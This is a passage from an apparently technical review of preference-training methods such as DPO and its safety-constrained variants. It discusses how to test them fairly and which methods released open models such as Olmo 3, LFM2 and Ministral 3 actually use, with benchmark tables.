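The same experiment shows how much the data matter. DPO initially gave safe responses only 55.4 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues raised this to 95.8 per cent without changing the loss. They first fine-tuned the model on safe responses, then dropped every pair whose two responses had the same safety label. If they had also introduced a new loss, readers might have credited it with the 40-point gain.

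A fair test would first set a limit on unsafe answers, for example 1 per cent. Researchers would tune every method to meet it on one set of prompts, then measure reward and violations on another. The baselines should include DPO on safety-relabelled pairs and a fixed weight on harm, since a developer could tune either to the same limit. Without a shared limit, the result depends on where each method sits on its trade-off between reward and safety. PD-DPO, for instance, could beat or lose to the same rival on reward, depending on its threshold.

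Each method also needs the same tuning budget. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings after about 30 per cent of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size, so researchers can abandon many poor settings early. They shouldn't use the loss on held-out pairs to choose between settings, because the setting with the lowest loss scored, on average, roughly halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks. After tuning, each method needs several training runs and a check that different seeds produce different models.

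Measuring rare violations requires many test prompts. A test needs about 2,300 answers per method to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in a thousand breaks a rule, a tester needs about 3,000 answers with no violations.

The judge should not be used to train the model or choose settings, and people should check a sample of its decisions, as Kim and colleagues did for SafeDPO. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a policy that refuses everything would meet any limit on harm.

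PD-DPO's main comparison does not meet this standard because it uses fixed multipliers, nor does MoCAN's test of its limits, which lacks an independent judge.

### What released models use

Developers of released models have a strong incentive to find out what works, so their choices are useful indirect evidence. The table covers seven reports on open models and training recipes: *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), *Olmo 3*, *Ministral 3* (2026), *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), *Jais 2* (2026), *Rufus-Air* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5*.

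| Report | Preference loss | Place in training |
|---|---|---|
| *LFM2 Technical Report* | Length-normalised relatives of DPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
| *Olmo 3* | DPO | Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| *Ministral 3* | Online DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | None | Reinforcement learning directly follows supervised fine-tuning |
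| *Jais 2* | DPO | After instruction fine-tuning |
| *Rufus-Air* | None | Reinforcement learning with a reward model takes its place |
| *Apertus 1.5* | DPO | After reinforcement learning, before a final stage based on a charter |

The developers who use a preference loss have mostly stayed close to standard DPO. Two common changes are dividing by response length, as SimPO does, and training on the policy's own responses. LFM2's developers sampled five responses per conversation from the fine-tuned model and combined them with existing answers, leaving about 700,000 conversations after filtering. Ministral 3's developers removed the reasoning from newly generated responses and scored only the final answers with a reward model.

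The two teams that chose reinforcement learning instead give different reasons. Every training prompt for Mellum2 has an answer that a program can check, so its developers saw no need for a reward model and the noise it would add. *Rufus-Air* deals with open-ended requests, which can't be checked this way. Its developers wanted the reward to act on the policy's own responses rather than on a fixed dataset. They also control length through the reward, by reducing it for answers that run too long, rather than through a margin in a preference loss.

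*Olmo 3* shows most clearly what each stage contributes. Its developers built preference pairs for their reasoning models without annotators, by treating a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred to one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Further supervised training on the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it, so Olmo learned something from the contrast between good and bad responses that it couldn't learn by imitating the good ones. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model. The last column gives the results of a longer reinforcement learning run, released as Olmo 3.1.

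| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved scores in mathematics and conversation but slightly lowered both scores for following explicit rules, and it barely changed safety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that passed automatic checks, produced most of the improvement in rule-following. Longer training then raised the safety score by nearly 15 points but cancelled DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. The developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, so the two methods complement each other in their work.

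None of the preference stages in these reports uses a constrained loss such as C-DPO or SafeDPO. In *Olmo 3*, the DPO stage addresses safety through its data, with about 6 per cent of the 200,000 prompts coming from safety datasets, and explicit rules are checked during reinforcement learning. These models therefore provide no evidence about how well constrained losses work in a full training pipeline. Their absence doesn't show that they fail, because developers may prefer DPO simply because it is familiar and has ready-made code.
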